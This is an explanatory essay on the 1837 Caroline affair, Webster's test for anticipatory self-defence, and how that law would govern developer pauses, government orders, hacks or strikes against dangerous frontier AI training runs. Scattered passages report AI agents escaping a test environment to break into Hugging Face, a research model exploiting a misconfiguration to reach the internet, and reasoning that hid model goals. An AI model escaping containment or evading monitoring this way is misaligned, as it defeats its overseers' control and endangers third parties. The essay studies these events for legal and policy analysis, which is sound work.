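# The Caroline imminence test and pre-emptive action against AI systems whose danger builds gradually

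## The Caroline affair and the test it left

The Caroline test is the customary standard in international law for anticipatory self-defence, meaning force that a state uses against an attack that is about to happen. It is named after the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that a force from British-ruled Canada burned on the Niagara River in December 1837. Under the test, a state may strike first only when the need to defend itself is immediate and leaves no alternative, and it may do no more than that need requires. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, worded the test in an 1841 letter to the British minister in Washington and repeated it in an 1842 letter to a special British envoy. Both letters appear in *Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster, Whilst Secretary of State* (1848).

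Commentators have since applied the test to the Cuban missile crisis, the Six-Day War of 1967 and Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. It could now also be applied to frontier AI systems, the models at or near the most capable level of their time. Developers make such a model in a training run, a computation that often lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips. The run produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who obtains them can copy them like any other file. The question is whether the test would allow a government to stop a training run in another country by force, before anyone is harmed, because it believes the run will produce something dangerous.

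Webster's test applies fairly easily to a missile being fuelled on a launch pad, because the country in its path knows that a blow is coming and roughly how long there is to prevent it. The test applies badly, if at all, to a model in training that gets a little better each week at breaking into the computers that run power grids. Nothing that happens in any one week looks like an attack, and no week is obviously the last in which to act, yet after four months the model can do what it could not do at the start. The test fits such cases poorly although the raid that produced it was itself a response to a danger that had been building for some time.

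### The raid

In December 1837 a rising against the colonial government of Upper Canada, now southern Ontario, collapsed within days. Its leader, William Lyon Mackenzie, fled with some of his followers to the American border, where sympathisers joined them. Together they occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River and proclaimed a republic there. The island had been Canadian territory since 1783, and Alastair Watt (1931), in *The case of Alexander McLeod*, judged that the British plea of self-defence would have been much weaker if any of the island had been American.

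Lord Ashburton, the envoy who came to Washington in 1842, dated the occupation to 16 December. By his account, men and ammunition then kept arriving from the American side, though no public authority had sent or obstructed them. By 29 December several hundred men held the island with twelve cannon, which Ashburton thought could only have come from a public arsenal, and were firing on the people who lived on the Canadian bank. British protests had achieved nothing, and an American militia regiment on a neighbouring island had watched without intervening.

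The *Caroline* ferried men and supplies to the island. On the night of 29 December Commander Andrew Drew of the Royal Navy led a party of volunteers in small boats from Chippewa, on the Canadian side, to capture it. They expected to find it at Navy Island, on British ground, but it was at Schlosser, on the New York bank. Drew went ahead anyway. Schlosser consisted of one house, used as a tavern, though some later writers describe a fort and guns there. By the British account, Drew's men boarded after a short fight, drove everyone ashore and tried to tow the steamboat back across the river. The current was too strong, so they set it on fire and let it drift. Watt found that it sank a mile or two above Niagara Falls, although in most popular versions it goes over the falls in flames. Watt also found that the evidence proves only one death, that of an American named Amos Durfee.

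### From a murder charge to a legal standard

The American government asked for an explanation within days and in May 1838 presented a formal demand for redress. It waited three years and three months for an answer. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, seems to have hoped the affair would be forgotten, and it might have been if New York had not arrested a Canadian deputy sheriff, Alexander McLeod, in November 1840 and charged him with murder and arson. McLeod had been five or six miles away on the night of the raid. Palmerston told Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, to leave the country if New York executed McLeod, and war would probably have followed.

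Fox formally demanded McLeod's release in March 1841, arguing that the raid had been a public act, carried out under orders to defend British territory, and that no foreign court could punish an individual for it. Webster, who had been in office for about a week, accepted the point about individuals. But if Britain claimed the raid as its own act, it had to justify the raid, and Webster's reply of 24 April 1841 set out what Britain would have to show.

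Webster's famous words are part of one sentence, late in a long letter that deals mostly with McLeod and the duties of neutral countries. Webster wrote that the British government would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many later texts print "no moment of deliberation", but the 1848 volume has "for" in the letters of both years.

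The next sentence added a condition. Even if the emergency entitled the Canadian authorities to enter the United States, they had to do "nothing unreasonable or excessive", since an act justified by necessity must be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". The test therefore has two parts, and a state can satisfy one while failing the other. The first governs whether a state may use force at all. It requires that there be no moment for deliberation and no choice of means, which lawyers now usually treat separately as imminence and necessity. The second, called proportionality, governs how much force the state may use.

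Webster then applied both parts of the test to the raid. Britain would have to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless, that Drew could not wait for daylight or try to tell the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough. It would also have to show that it was necessary to attack in the dark while unarmed men were asleep on board, and then to set the boat on fire above a waterfall without caring whether anyone was still on it. He did not believe all this had been necessary.

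Webster wrote this formula as an advocate. He was telling an opponent what it had to prove, so he had every reason to set the bar high, and his letter cites no treaty or earlier case for the phrase. There was also a serious reason for strictness, which President John Tyler gave to Congress in December 1841. Tyler argued that the border was too long for either country to guard completely, so sudden outbreaks were bound to happen. If each government could cross over and take revenge whenever one did, without first protesting and without any pressing necessity, the result would be general war.

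American newspapers had printed the letter by the summer of 1841. In 1842 a Philadelphia prosecutor named Dallas repeated its phrase nearly word for word against a sailor on trial for unlawful homicide after a shipwreck, in which sixteen people had lost their lives to keep a lifeboat afloat. Dallas argued that the danger had to be instant. Extreme peril was not enough, and neither was certain death if it still lay in the future. This is about as strict a reading as the words allow, because under it no degree of certainty makes up for distance in time.

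### A supply line, and an argument nobody won

Palmerston finally answered the demand for redress on 27 August 1841, in a letter that the U.S. Senate printed in 1843. He refused to pay anything. He wrote that capturing the steamboat was meant to stop more men and supplies from reaching Navy Island and to prevent the force already there from using the boat to cross to the Canadian mainland. The British commanders had acted quickly because delay would have undermined both aims.

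Palmerston answered the American complaints about method by saying that a surprise at night was the way to take the boat with the least bloodshed, and that the raiders had checked that nobody remained on board before they burned it. As for the violation of neutral territory, he argued that New York had either let the invaders arm themselves on its soil or lost control of the district to them. In either case, he thought, the territory had forfeited the respect due to a neutral.

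A year later, Ashburton described the danger in much the same way. He said the *Caroline* was the means by which the numbers and arms on the island were "hourly increasing". Neither man based the case on an attack expected at a particular hour. Drew's party destroyed the ship because it was supplying the force on the island, which would otherwise have kept growing.

The *Caroline* gives some support to using force against a danger that accumulates, but part of the danger in that case had already become an attack. The rebels had invaded Canadian territory and were firing cannon at the people across the water, so the British were anticipating the next stage of a fight that had begun. A state that cuts the supplies behind an attack in progress has a stronger justification than one that destroys a build-up nobody has yet used.

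Ashburton accepted the formula and argued that the facts met it. Suppose, he wrote, that a man stands on ground where you have no right to follow him and strikes at you with a weapon long enough to reach you. How long must you wait for whoever has authority there to stop him? No American official had shown any sign of stopping the men on Navy Island, and Ashburton did not see how a government with a duty to protect its people could have waited longer.

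He handled the clause about deliberation more ingeniously. In his account, the British had planned to take the steamboat on their own side of the line. The question of entering American territory arose only when Drew came round the point of the island in the dark and saw the boat on the far shore, when he had no time to consider it. If this argument works, the clause applies only to a few minutes on the river and not to the plan itself, for which the British had chosen the hour with some care. Most planned operations include a few minutes like that, so a test that a state could pass by pointing to them would not exclude very much.

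He also conceded that the British government regarded the violation of territory as a serious matter and would regret its happening again, and he was sorry that nobody had offered an explanation and an apology at the time. Webster replied on 6 August 1842 that the two governments agreed on the principles and differed only on whether the facts of the *Caroline* showed that kind of necessity. Tyler, he wrote, would accept the assurances and drop the complaint.

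Watt concluded that Britain had by then virtually conceded the redress it had earlier refused. That seems right about the apology but too strong about the law. Ashburton still maintained that Britain's justification was as good as any that a state had ever offered in such a case, and Webster never said he agreed. The two countries settled on a rule but left open whether the attack on the *Caroline* had complied with it. Anyone who cites the *Caroline* as an example of lawful anticipatory self-defence is taking Britain's side in that unresolved dispute.

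### The rule since 1945

In the 1840s a government that had suffered such a raid could respond with reprisals or general war, and the American government said it could do so over the *Caroline*. The 1945 United Nations Charter took that choice away. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. "Use of force" here means military or equivalent coercion by one state against another.

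Article 51 contains the exception for self-defence. Nothing in the Charter impairs the "inherent right" of a state to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately. Only grave uses of force count as armed attacks, so a state can be the victim of unlawful force and still have no right under Article 51 to respond with force.

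In 1946 the Nuremberg Tribunal, which tried the leaders of Nazi Germany, gave Webster's phrase judicial authority. The defence had argued that Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 to forestall an Allied landing there. The judges answered that such action on foreign territory is lawful only in a necessity of the kind described in the *Caroline* correspondence, quoting the version of the formula that includes "moment of". They ruled the invasions of Norway and Denmark acts of aggressive war. They also rejected the claim that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to act, and held that a plea of self-defence must in the end be open to investigation and judgment by others.

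The Tribunal was judging events of 1940, however, so its endorsement shows what custom required before the Charter existed. Lawyers still dispute whether any right to strike first survived 1945. Some read the phrase "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 as permitting force only once an attack has begun. Others hold that the article left the older customary right in place, along with Webster's limits on it.

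## Which shutdowns, quarantines and strikes the test governs

The burning of the *Caroline* became a dispute between governments because a British naval officer led the raid, on American ground, without American permission. If any one of those facts had been different, Webster would have had no reason to write his letter. In March 1838, ten weeks after the raid, Congress authorised customs officers and marshals to seize vessels and arms near the border when they had probable cause to believe the vessels or arms were intended for an expedition against a neighbouring country. A marshal who stopped a supply boat under that act did not have to show that there was no moment for deliberation, even if the boat, its cargo and the danger to Canada were the same as in the *Caroline* case.

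The test therefore governs force that one state uses in another's territory without that state's consent. Suppose a company in one country, the host, is three months into a five-month training run. The company's evaluations show the model getting steadily better at breaking into the computers that run power grids, and a neighbouring state believes the finished model could black out its cities. The company might stop the run itself. The host government might order it to stop, on its own initiative or at the neighbour's request. Or the neighbour might act alone, by hacking the data centre or firing a missile at it. The danger is the same in each case, but the Caroline test applies only to the missile and to a hack serious enough to count as force.

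### The developer stops its own run

A company needs no justification under international law to switch off its own computers. It has to answer to its investors, its customers and anyone who relied on its safety promises, but it does not have to prove that the danger is near or even real.

OpenAI, one of the leading American developers, did this more than once in 2026. In July, agents running on its experimental models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra and was pausing some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity it means, roughly, that a model can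 find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches this level during development, OpenAI must put safeguards around the development itself, whether or not it plans to release the model.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had meanwhile tightened its monitoring. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

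A second pause followed within weeks. Monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the episode in November. By then, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, and output from its frontier research models also stopped if the control system failed.

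These rules reverse Webster's burden of proof. He required the government that had used force to prove its emergency, so any doubt counted against acting. OpenAI paused because it could not exclude a danger, and its monitoring rule treats unresolved doubt as a reason to stop. This reversal is easy to accept when the party that stops the run also bears the consequences and can restart it twelve days later.

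A voluntary pause is a weak safeguard because it depends on the developer noticing the problem and choosing to act. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of the new monitoring also relies on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by the rival developer Anthropic, in which such reasoning did not always reflect the model's goals.

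### The host government orders a stop

If the company refuses to stop, its own government can force it to, provided domestic law gives an official that power. The government must then prove what the statute requires, and a court can check whether it has. American state laws on frontier AI grant surprisingly little power of this kind.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage.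 A developer whose framework promises a pause at a given threshold breaks the law if it carries on. But the statute does not require such a promise, and a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a training run. It uses the word "imminent" only to set a reporting deadline. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four types of reportable incident require that harm has already occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around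 controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The model that got online in September injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty under this rule to report the incident unless the model's exploit counted as that kind of deception.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk. Developers have 72 hours for other incidents, and large ones must file a statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop or operate a frontier model there, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement covers the company's identity, contacts and ownership, so it works as a register rather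 than a licence. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act does not. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two and adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require such audits. The audits only produce findings, so stopping a run would still require a separate power.

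California nearly adopted a stronger rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to build in a way to carry out a full shutdown before they began training. It would also have imposed civil penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so imminence would have helped decide when the state could penalise a developer.

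Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission may request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to show that harm is imminent. The Act uses the phrase "imminent threat" in its provisions on policing, which let the police use otherwise restricted AI tools when there is a specific and imminent threat to life.

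The European powers still fit the example poorly, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning, possibly in the middle of training, that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold. Otherwise, the Commission has little power over an unreleased model in its third month. It can act before harm is imminent, but mostly after release. The American states receive incident reports but cannot order a stop under these statutes.

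A court can intervene before an unlawful practice begins, because California's unfair-competition statute lets it restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in one. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI under its older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, seeking an injunction and abatement, which is an order to remove the source of the danger. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state also wants $2,500 for each proven violation. The state does need evidence that would persuade a judge, and the company can contest it. Such a suit would be the host government's most promising route in the example, though the company might well finish its run before the judge ruled.

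Governments can also ask companies to pause their work. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays an early December 2026 New York Times report that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both had told the government before the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) described no immediate threat and announced no pause, though the companies had restricted access to the findings. The agency acted before any public harm and without force, and it had no legal threshold to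 meet because it was only making a request, which a company may decline.

### What quarantine law requires in place of imminence

Public-health law, which is older than AI law, lets governments confine people who have not yet harmed anyone. American federal law lets officers detain a traveller whom they reasonably believe to have one of a short list of diseases. If the disease cannot spread yet, they may still detain the traveller if it would be likely to cause a public health emergency once it spread. Federal regulations then require officials to reassess the detention order within 72 hours.

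European human rights law is stricter about alternatives. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Sweden's confinement of a man with HIV to a hospital. The court required that the spread of the disease be dangerous to the public and that detention be the last resort, after the authorities had considered milder measures and found them insufficient. It ruled against Sweden, which had not met the second requirement.

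Quarantine law thus keeps something like Webster's "no choice of means" but drops his "no moment for deliberation". A grave enough disease can justify quarantine even when no one is about to catch it, a trade-off the Philadelphia prosecutor of 1842 rejected. A half-trained model that cannot yet black out a power grid, but probably will be able to in two months, looks much like a patient in the incubation period.

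The comparison with quarantine is weaker in two respects. Doctors know from earlier patients how long incubation lasts and what usually follows, but nobody has a comparable record of what models do in their fourth month of training. Quarantine also tends to end by itself, since the patient either falls ill or proves healthy, whereas an isolated model is no safer after three weeks than on the first day and has to stay isolated until somebody makes it safe. However, quarantine deprives a person of liberty, while isolating a model mostly loses its developer time and money, so there is a reasonable case for a lower threshold for early action.

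### The neighbour asks the host to act

If the neighbour persuades the host to halt the run, domestic law still decides whether the host may give the order. No state has used force or entered another's territory, so the neighbour does not have to meet the Caroline test.

The neighbouring state may have a legal argument, though. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Palmerston had made a similar complaint when he accused New York of letting the rebels arm on its soil. The neighbour would have to show that the host knew what the model was likely to do, and that the model would infringe the neighbour's rights. A finished model that its owner merely keeps on a server might not meet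 the second requirement.

Pressure on the host state changes the legal position only in extreme cases. A threat to bomb the data centre unless the host closes it would itself fall under Article 2(4) of the Charter. A trade embargo probably would not breach Article 2(4) or the rule against intervention, because in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the court declined to treat American economic measures against Nicaragua as unlawful intervention.

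The host might also invite the neighbour's own engineers, or even its soldiers, to shut the place down. Consent makes an otherwise unlawful operation lawful, but the neighbour must prove that someone with authority to speak for the host gave it and that the operation stayed within its terms. The host can withdraw consent. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the same court found that the Congo had withdrawn its permission for Ugandan troops to be on its territory and had needed no particular formality to do so. Troops who stayed after that would need another justification, and if they claimed anticipatory self-defence, the Caroline test would apply.

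The neighbour cannot send in its officials with its own order, though a statute may well cover companies abroad. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, and that the New York law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. But a state's power to enforce a statute abroad is narrower. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case (1927) that a state may not exercise its power in another's territory unless some rule permits it.

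### The neighbour hacks the data centre

The law that governs a hack depends on its effects, which can range from reading a file to wrecking a building. The usual reference is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law on cyber operations by independent experts invited by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia. The manual is not binding, but many governments use it as a starting point. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would be one. It lists factors that states are likely to weigh, including how severe the damage is, how directly and quickly it follows, and whether the operation has a military character. A hack that causes physical destruction usually counts as force. The standard example is the Stuxnet malware, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came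 to light in 2010.

An operation below that level may still breach the host's sovereignty. In *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem sets out the manual's two routes to a breach, which are infringing the state's territorial integrity and interfering with or taking over functions that belong to government. Private ownership of the machines makes no difference to the first route, since they stand on the host's territory. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and van Benthem suggests that such designations could affect how the duty to respect sovereignty applies to them.

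Applied to the training run, this gives different answers for operations that would all look like "stopping the model" to the people who ordered them:

- If the neighbour disables the cooling so that thousands of chips burn out, it has very probably used force, and only self-defence or the Security Council can make that lawful.
- If it disables the machines so that the owner has to repair or replace parts, it has probably breached sovereignty. The experts accepted that loss of function can be enough but could not agree on exactly how much.
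- If it deletes the model weights and leaves the hardware working, it is in the area where the experts did not agree at all, although this might cost the company more than the ruined chips would.
- If it cuts the data centre off from the internet for a week, which is a quarantine imposed from abroad, the answer again depends on how much function the host has lost.

The third case is difficult because deleting the weights is the obvious way to stop a dangerous model, but the rules on force developed around physical damage. Some governments would go further than the manual. In its 2019 statement on international law in cyberspace, France left open the possibility that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force, and treated any unauthorised penetration of French systems as a possible breach of sovereignty. Britain has maintained since 2018 that there is no separate rule of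 sovereignty for cyber operations, so on its view deleting the weights would be unlawful only if it was serious enough to count as force or if it coerced the host in a matter that international law leaves the host to decide.

A hack short of force does not have to pass the Caroline test, but the neighbour still needs a legal ground if the hack breaks an obligation. It might call the hack a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act that pressures another state to stop its own violation. It would then have to prove that the host had broken an obligation first, perhaps the duty from *Corfu Channel*, and normally that it had called on the host to comply. Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible, which favours cutting a cable over deleting the only copy of the weights. If the host has done nothing wrong, the neighbour's main remaining ground is the plea of necessity,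 a separate excuse with its own conditions.

### The neighbour fires a missile

A missile strike on the data centre uses force on another state's territory without that state's consent. If the Security Council found a threat to the peace and authorised the strike, the neighbour would not need to claim self-defence. Otherwise it could rely only on Article 51 and whatever survives of the customary right of self-defence. It would have to prove that an armed attack had begun or, if the right extends that far, was imminent. It would also have to prove that nothing short of force would have averted the attack and that the strike went no further than necessary.

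In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States argued before the International Court of Justice that it had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Gulf in response to a missile that hit a tanker and a mine that damaged a warship. The court held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible for those attacks. It found the evidence insufficient, though it considered the evidence on the mine highly suggestive. Both attacks had already happened and left wreckage to examine. The neighbour in the example would have test results from a model that has attacked nobody, and would lose its case because of the same doubt that led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra.

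## Whether a dangerous AI system counts as an armed attack

Even if the neighbour's test results left no doubt that the finished model could black out its cities, the neighbour would still have to identify the armed attack it was defending itself against. So far, a company has only bought chips and trained a model on them.

The answer depends on who would do the harm. A rival government might be building the system to use it. A private developer might lose control of a system that then damages other countries. Criminals might get hold of a model that had worked as its developer intended. In each case, a state that relies on Article 51 has to show that the harm is grave enough to count as an armed attack. It usually also has to show that another state is responsible, and some lawyers would add that the other state must have intended the harm.

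### How grave the harm must be

In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels had received weapons from Nicaragua. The court held that a raid by irregular fighters qualifies as an armed attack if a state sent them and the raid's "scale and effects" would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. A frontier incident does not qualify. Neither does supplying weapons to rebels, which is partly why the American defence failed.

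The United States treats any use of force as an armed attack, as Roscini (2026) notes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*. On this view, a hack that burned out one substation could in principle justify an armed response, if that response were necessary and proportionate. Most other governments would require more serious harm.

The court has also said that the rules apply whatever weapon a state uses, so the consequences of a blackout matter more than how somebody caused it. Those consequences vary widely. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours, and few people would compare that to a bombing raid. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texan homes without electricity, and Texas counted 246 deaths, most of them from cold. If a foreign government had caused a blackout like the one in Texas,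 it would be hard to argue that the effects fell short of an armed attack.

### A rival state builds the system in order to attack

Attribution, the legal step of treating someone's conduct as a state's own, is easiest when the state's forces run the AI system. A state is responsible for its army and intelligence services even when they exceed their orders, as Marques (2026), a researcher in law and cybersecurity, stresses in discussing autonomous cyber operations. It is responsible for a private company's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct.

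In *Nicaragua*, the court set a high threshold for attributing an armed group's acts to a state. The United States had paid, trained and equipped the contras and helped choose their targets, but the court would not attribute their abuses of civilians to it without proof that it had effective control of the operations involved. So a defence ministry that buys a laboratory's models in bulk is not responsible for everything the laboratory does, but it is responsible for a break-in to a power grid if it ordered the laboratory to carry it out.

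We assume the rival also has the intent, though that may be hard to prove, but it has not yet attacked. International law does not generally treat acquiring a weapon as using it. The International Court of Justice said in *Nicaragua* that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one, and in 1996 it did not accept that merely possessing nuclear weapons amounts to an unlawful threat. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in 1625 that a neighbour's growing power is no ground for war, even if the neighbour may one day be dangerous. Roscini finds no basis in Article 51 or in the general practice of states for using force against an attack that is merely possible.

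This reluctance makes even more sense for AI than for missiles. A power company would also want a model that can find flaws in grid software, because it could then repair them. The model's capabilities are therefore weak evidence of what its owner will do with it, and the neighbour needs other evidence as well.

An order to attack would be the best evidence that an armed attack has begun. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein held that an armed attack can begin before anyone suffers harm, once the attacker has irreversibly committed itself. He argued that if the American navy had sunk the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States would have been responding to an attack already under way. The AI equivalent would be a command that sends AI agents into a neighbouring state's power grid with no plan to recall them.

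It is less clear whether preparations count as an armed attack. The rival might train its model on a replica of the neighbour's control systems, or plant hidden access in the real ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) reads state practice as showing that placing attack-capable software in another state's networks is not a use of force, however large the intrusion, though it may be an unlawful threat. In February 2024, American agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had gained access to critical infrastructure so that the group could disrupt it later. The FBI had already removed the group's malware from hundreds of routers under a court order, and the US government did not claim a right to strike.

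A declared intention to attack has limited legal effect. Threatening unlawful force breaches Article 2(4), but Article 51 requires an armed attack and does not mention threats. A hostile speech is mainly useful as evidence of what the capability is for. If the rival had a model able to black out the neighbour, already had the necessary access, and had a minister issuing ultimatums, the dispute would mainly be about how near the attack had to be before the neighbour could lawfully use force.

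### The argument that the capability is itself the attack

Some people would object that a sufficiently powerful system would leave nothing to defend by the time its owner used it. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarises a version of this premise from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. In this version, the first nation to build superintelligence could use it to produce more powerful systems and to improve its cyber operations, battlefield strategy and military research. These advances might put it in a position of strength even against countries with nuclear weapons.

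Their argument is a strategic one about what rivals will do, but a lawyer could build on it. Article 2(4) protects a state's political independence as well as its territory. If the owner of the finished system could overrule every other government without using force, the loss would be comparable to conquest, yet a right of self-defence that arises only once force is used would never arise. On this view, the completed system, or perhaps the last stage of building it, is equivalent to an armed attack.

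The International Court of Justice came closest to supporting this argument in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. But that passage concerns how a state may fight once it has a right to defend itself, not whether a danger to its survival counts as an armed attack.

The Cuban missile crisis is a closer parallel, and it weighs against treating a dangerous AI system as an armed attack. In October 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that a weapon did not have to be fired to put a nation in maximum peril. But his lawyers chose not to base the naval blockade of Cuba on Article 51, and relied mainly on a vote by the Organization of American States. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser at the time, later wrote that stretching "armed attack" to cover threatening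 deployments would leave the decision to use force to each government alone.

The argument would also justify too much. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and by this reasoning the Soviet Union could lawfully have bombed the American factories that made it. Applied to AI, the argument would give every rival of the leading power the right to strike at the same moment, based on a forecast. Such a strike would itself be an armed attack on any ordinary reading, so the leading power could then lawfully strike back. The argument does identify a gap in the law, since a state might lose its independence without anything the Charter's drafters would have recognised as violence. But that gap is a better reason to change the law than to stretch the meaning of "attack".

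### A private developer loses control

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post from the blog Future of Citizenship, discusses how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a small example of rogue AI. OpenAI's agents escaped while it was testing their hacking abilities, according to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Nobody died, and the break-in fell far short of the standard for an armed attack in *Nicaragua*. Suppose a later system copied itself onto rented servers and shut down hospitals in another country, and many patients died.

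The harm might then be grave enough, but a state is not ordinarily responsible for what a private company does, and even less so for what the company's software does against the company's wishes. The state can become responsible later. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial assault to Iran, but it held that the occupation became an act of Iran once the country's leaders approved it and decided to continue it. A host government that refused to switch off an escaped system and began using the damage as leverage in negotiations would be in much the same position.

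If no state is responsible, the victim has to argue that an armed attack does not need a state behind it. In a 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice described Article 51 as applying to an attack by one state against another. Many governments disagree, pointing out that the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But their argument is about groups such as al-Qaeda, whose members plan violence and can choose to stop. An escaped AI system that no one directs may look more like an industrial disaster such as the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, which spread fallout across Europe but which no government called an armed attack.

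The position is different if the escaped system belongs to a government laboratory. The state is then responsible for the laboratory's conduct, and the dispute moves to whether force that nobody intended can breach Article 2(4). Most lawyers who write on the subject think the rule requires intent, but Buchan shows that they could mean different things by it:

- If specific intent is necessary, a state breaches the rule only when it meant to hit the particular target it hit.
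- If hostile intent is necessary, the state must have meant to use force against the country that suffered. Hitting the wrong building there is a breach, but hitting the wrong country is not. Buchan finds this the usual view among the few who have considered the question.
- If general intent is enough, a state that launches a forcible operation answers for the force wherever it lands.

Releasing malware meant for one country that wrecks machines in another breaches Article 2(4) only if general intent is enough. Even then, a research model's escape during a test is not a breach, because nobody launched the model to use force.

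Buchan rejects the intent requirement altogether. He thinks a state is responsible for force that it causes, whether or not it was at fault. His opponents rely partly on analogies with the Kellogg-Briand Pact and with unlawful threats. The Pact, which preceded Article 2(4), outlawed war as an instrument of national policy in 1928, and governments adopt policies deliberately. Unlawful threats require intent, and the Charter bans them in the same sentence as the use of force. Buchan replies that the Charter's ban is wider than the Pact's, and that threats and uses of force are separate wrongs with different conditions.

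Both sides also cite NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American pilots hit because their maps were out of date. China protested that the bombing violated its sovereignty and the diplomatic conventions, but did not cite the ban on force. Those who require hostile intent take this omission as support. Buchan answers that China spoke of an attack and called it a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said the bombing violated the Charter. This is thin evidence for either side, because China's words fit a complaint about embassies just as well as one about force, and an angry government in a Security Council debate does not choose its words as carefully as a legal scholar would.

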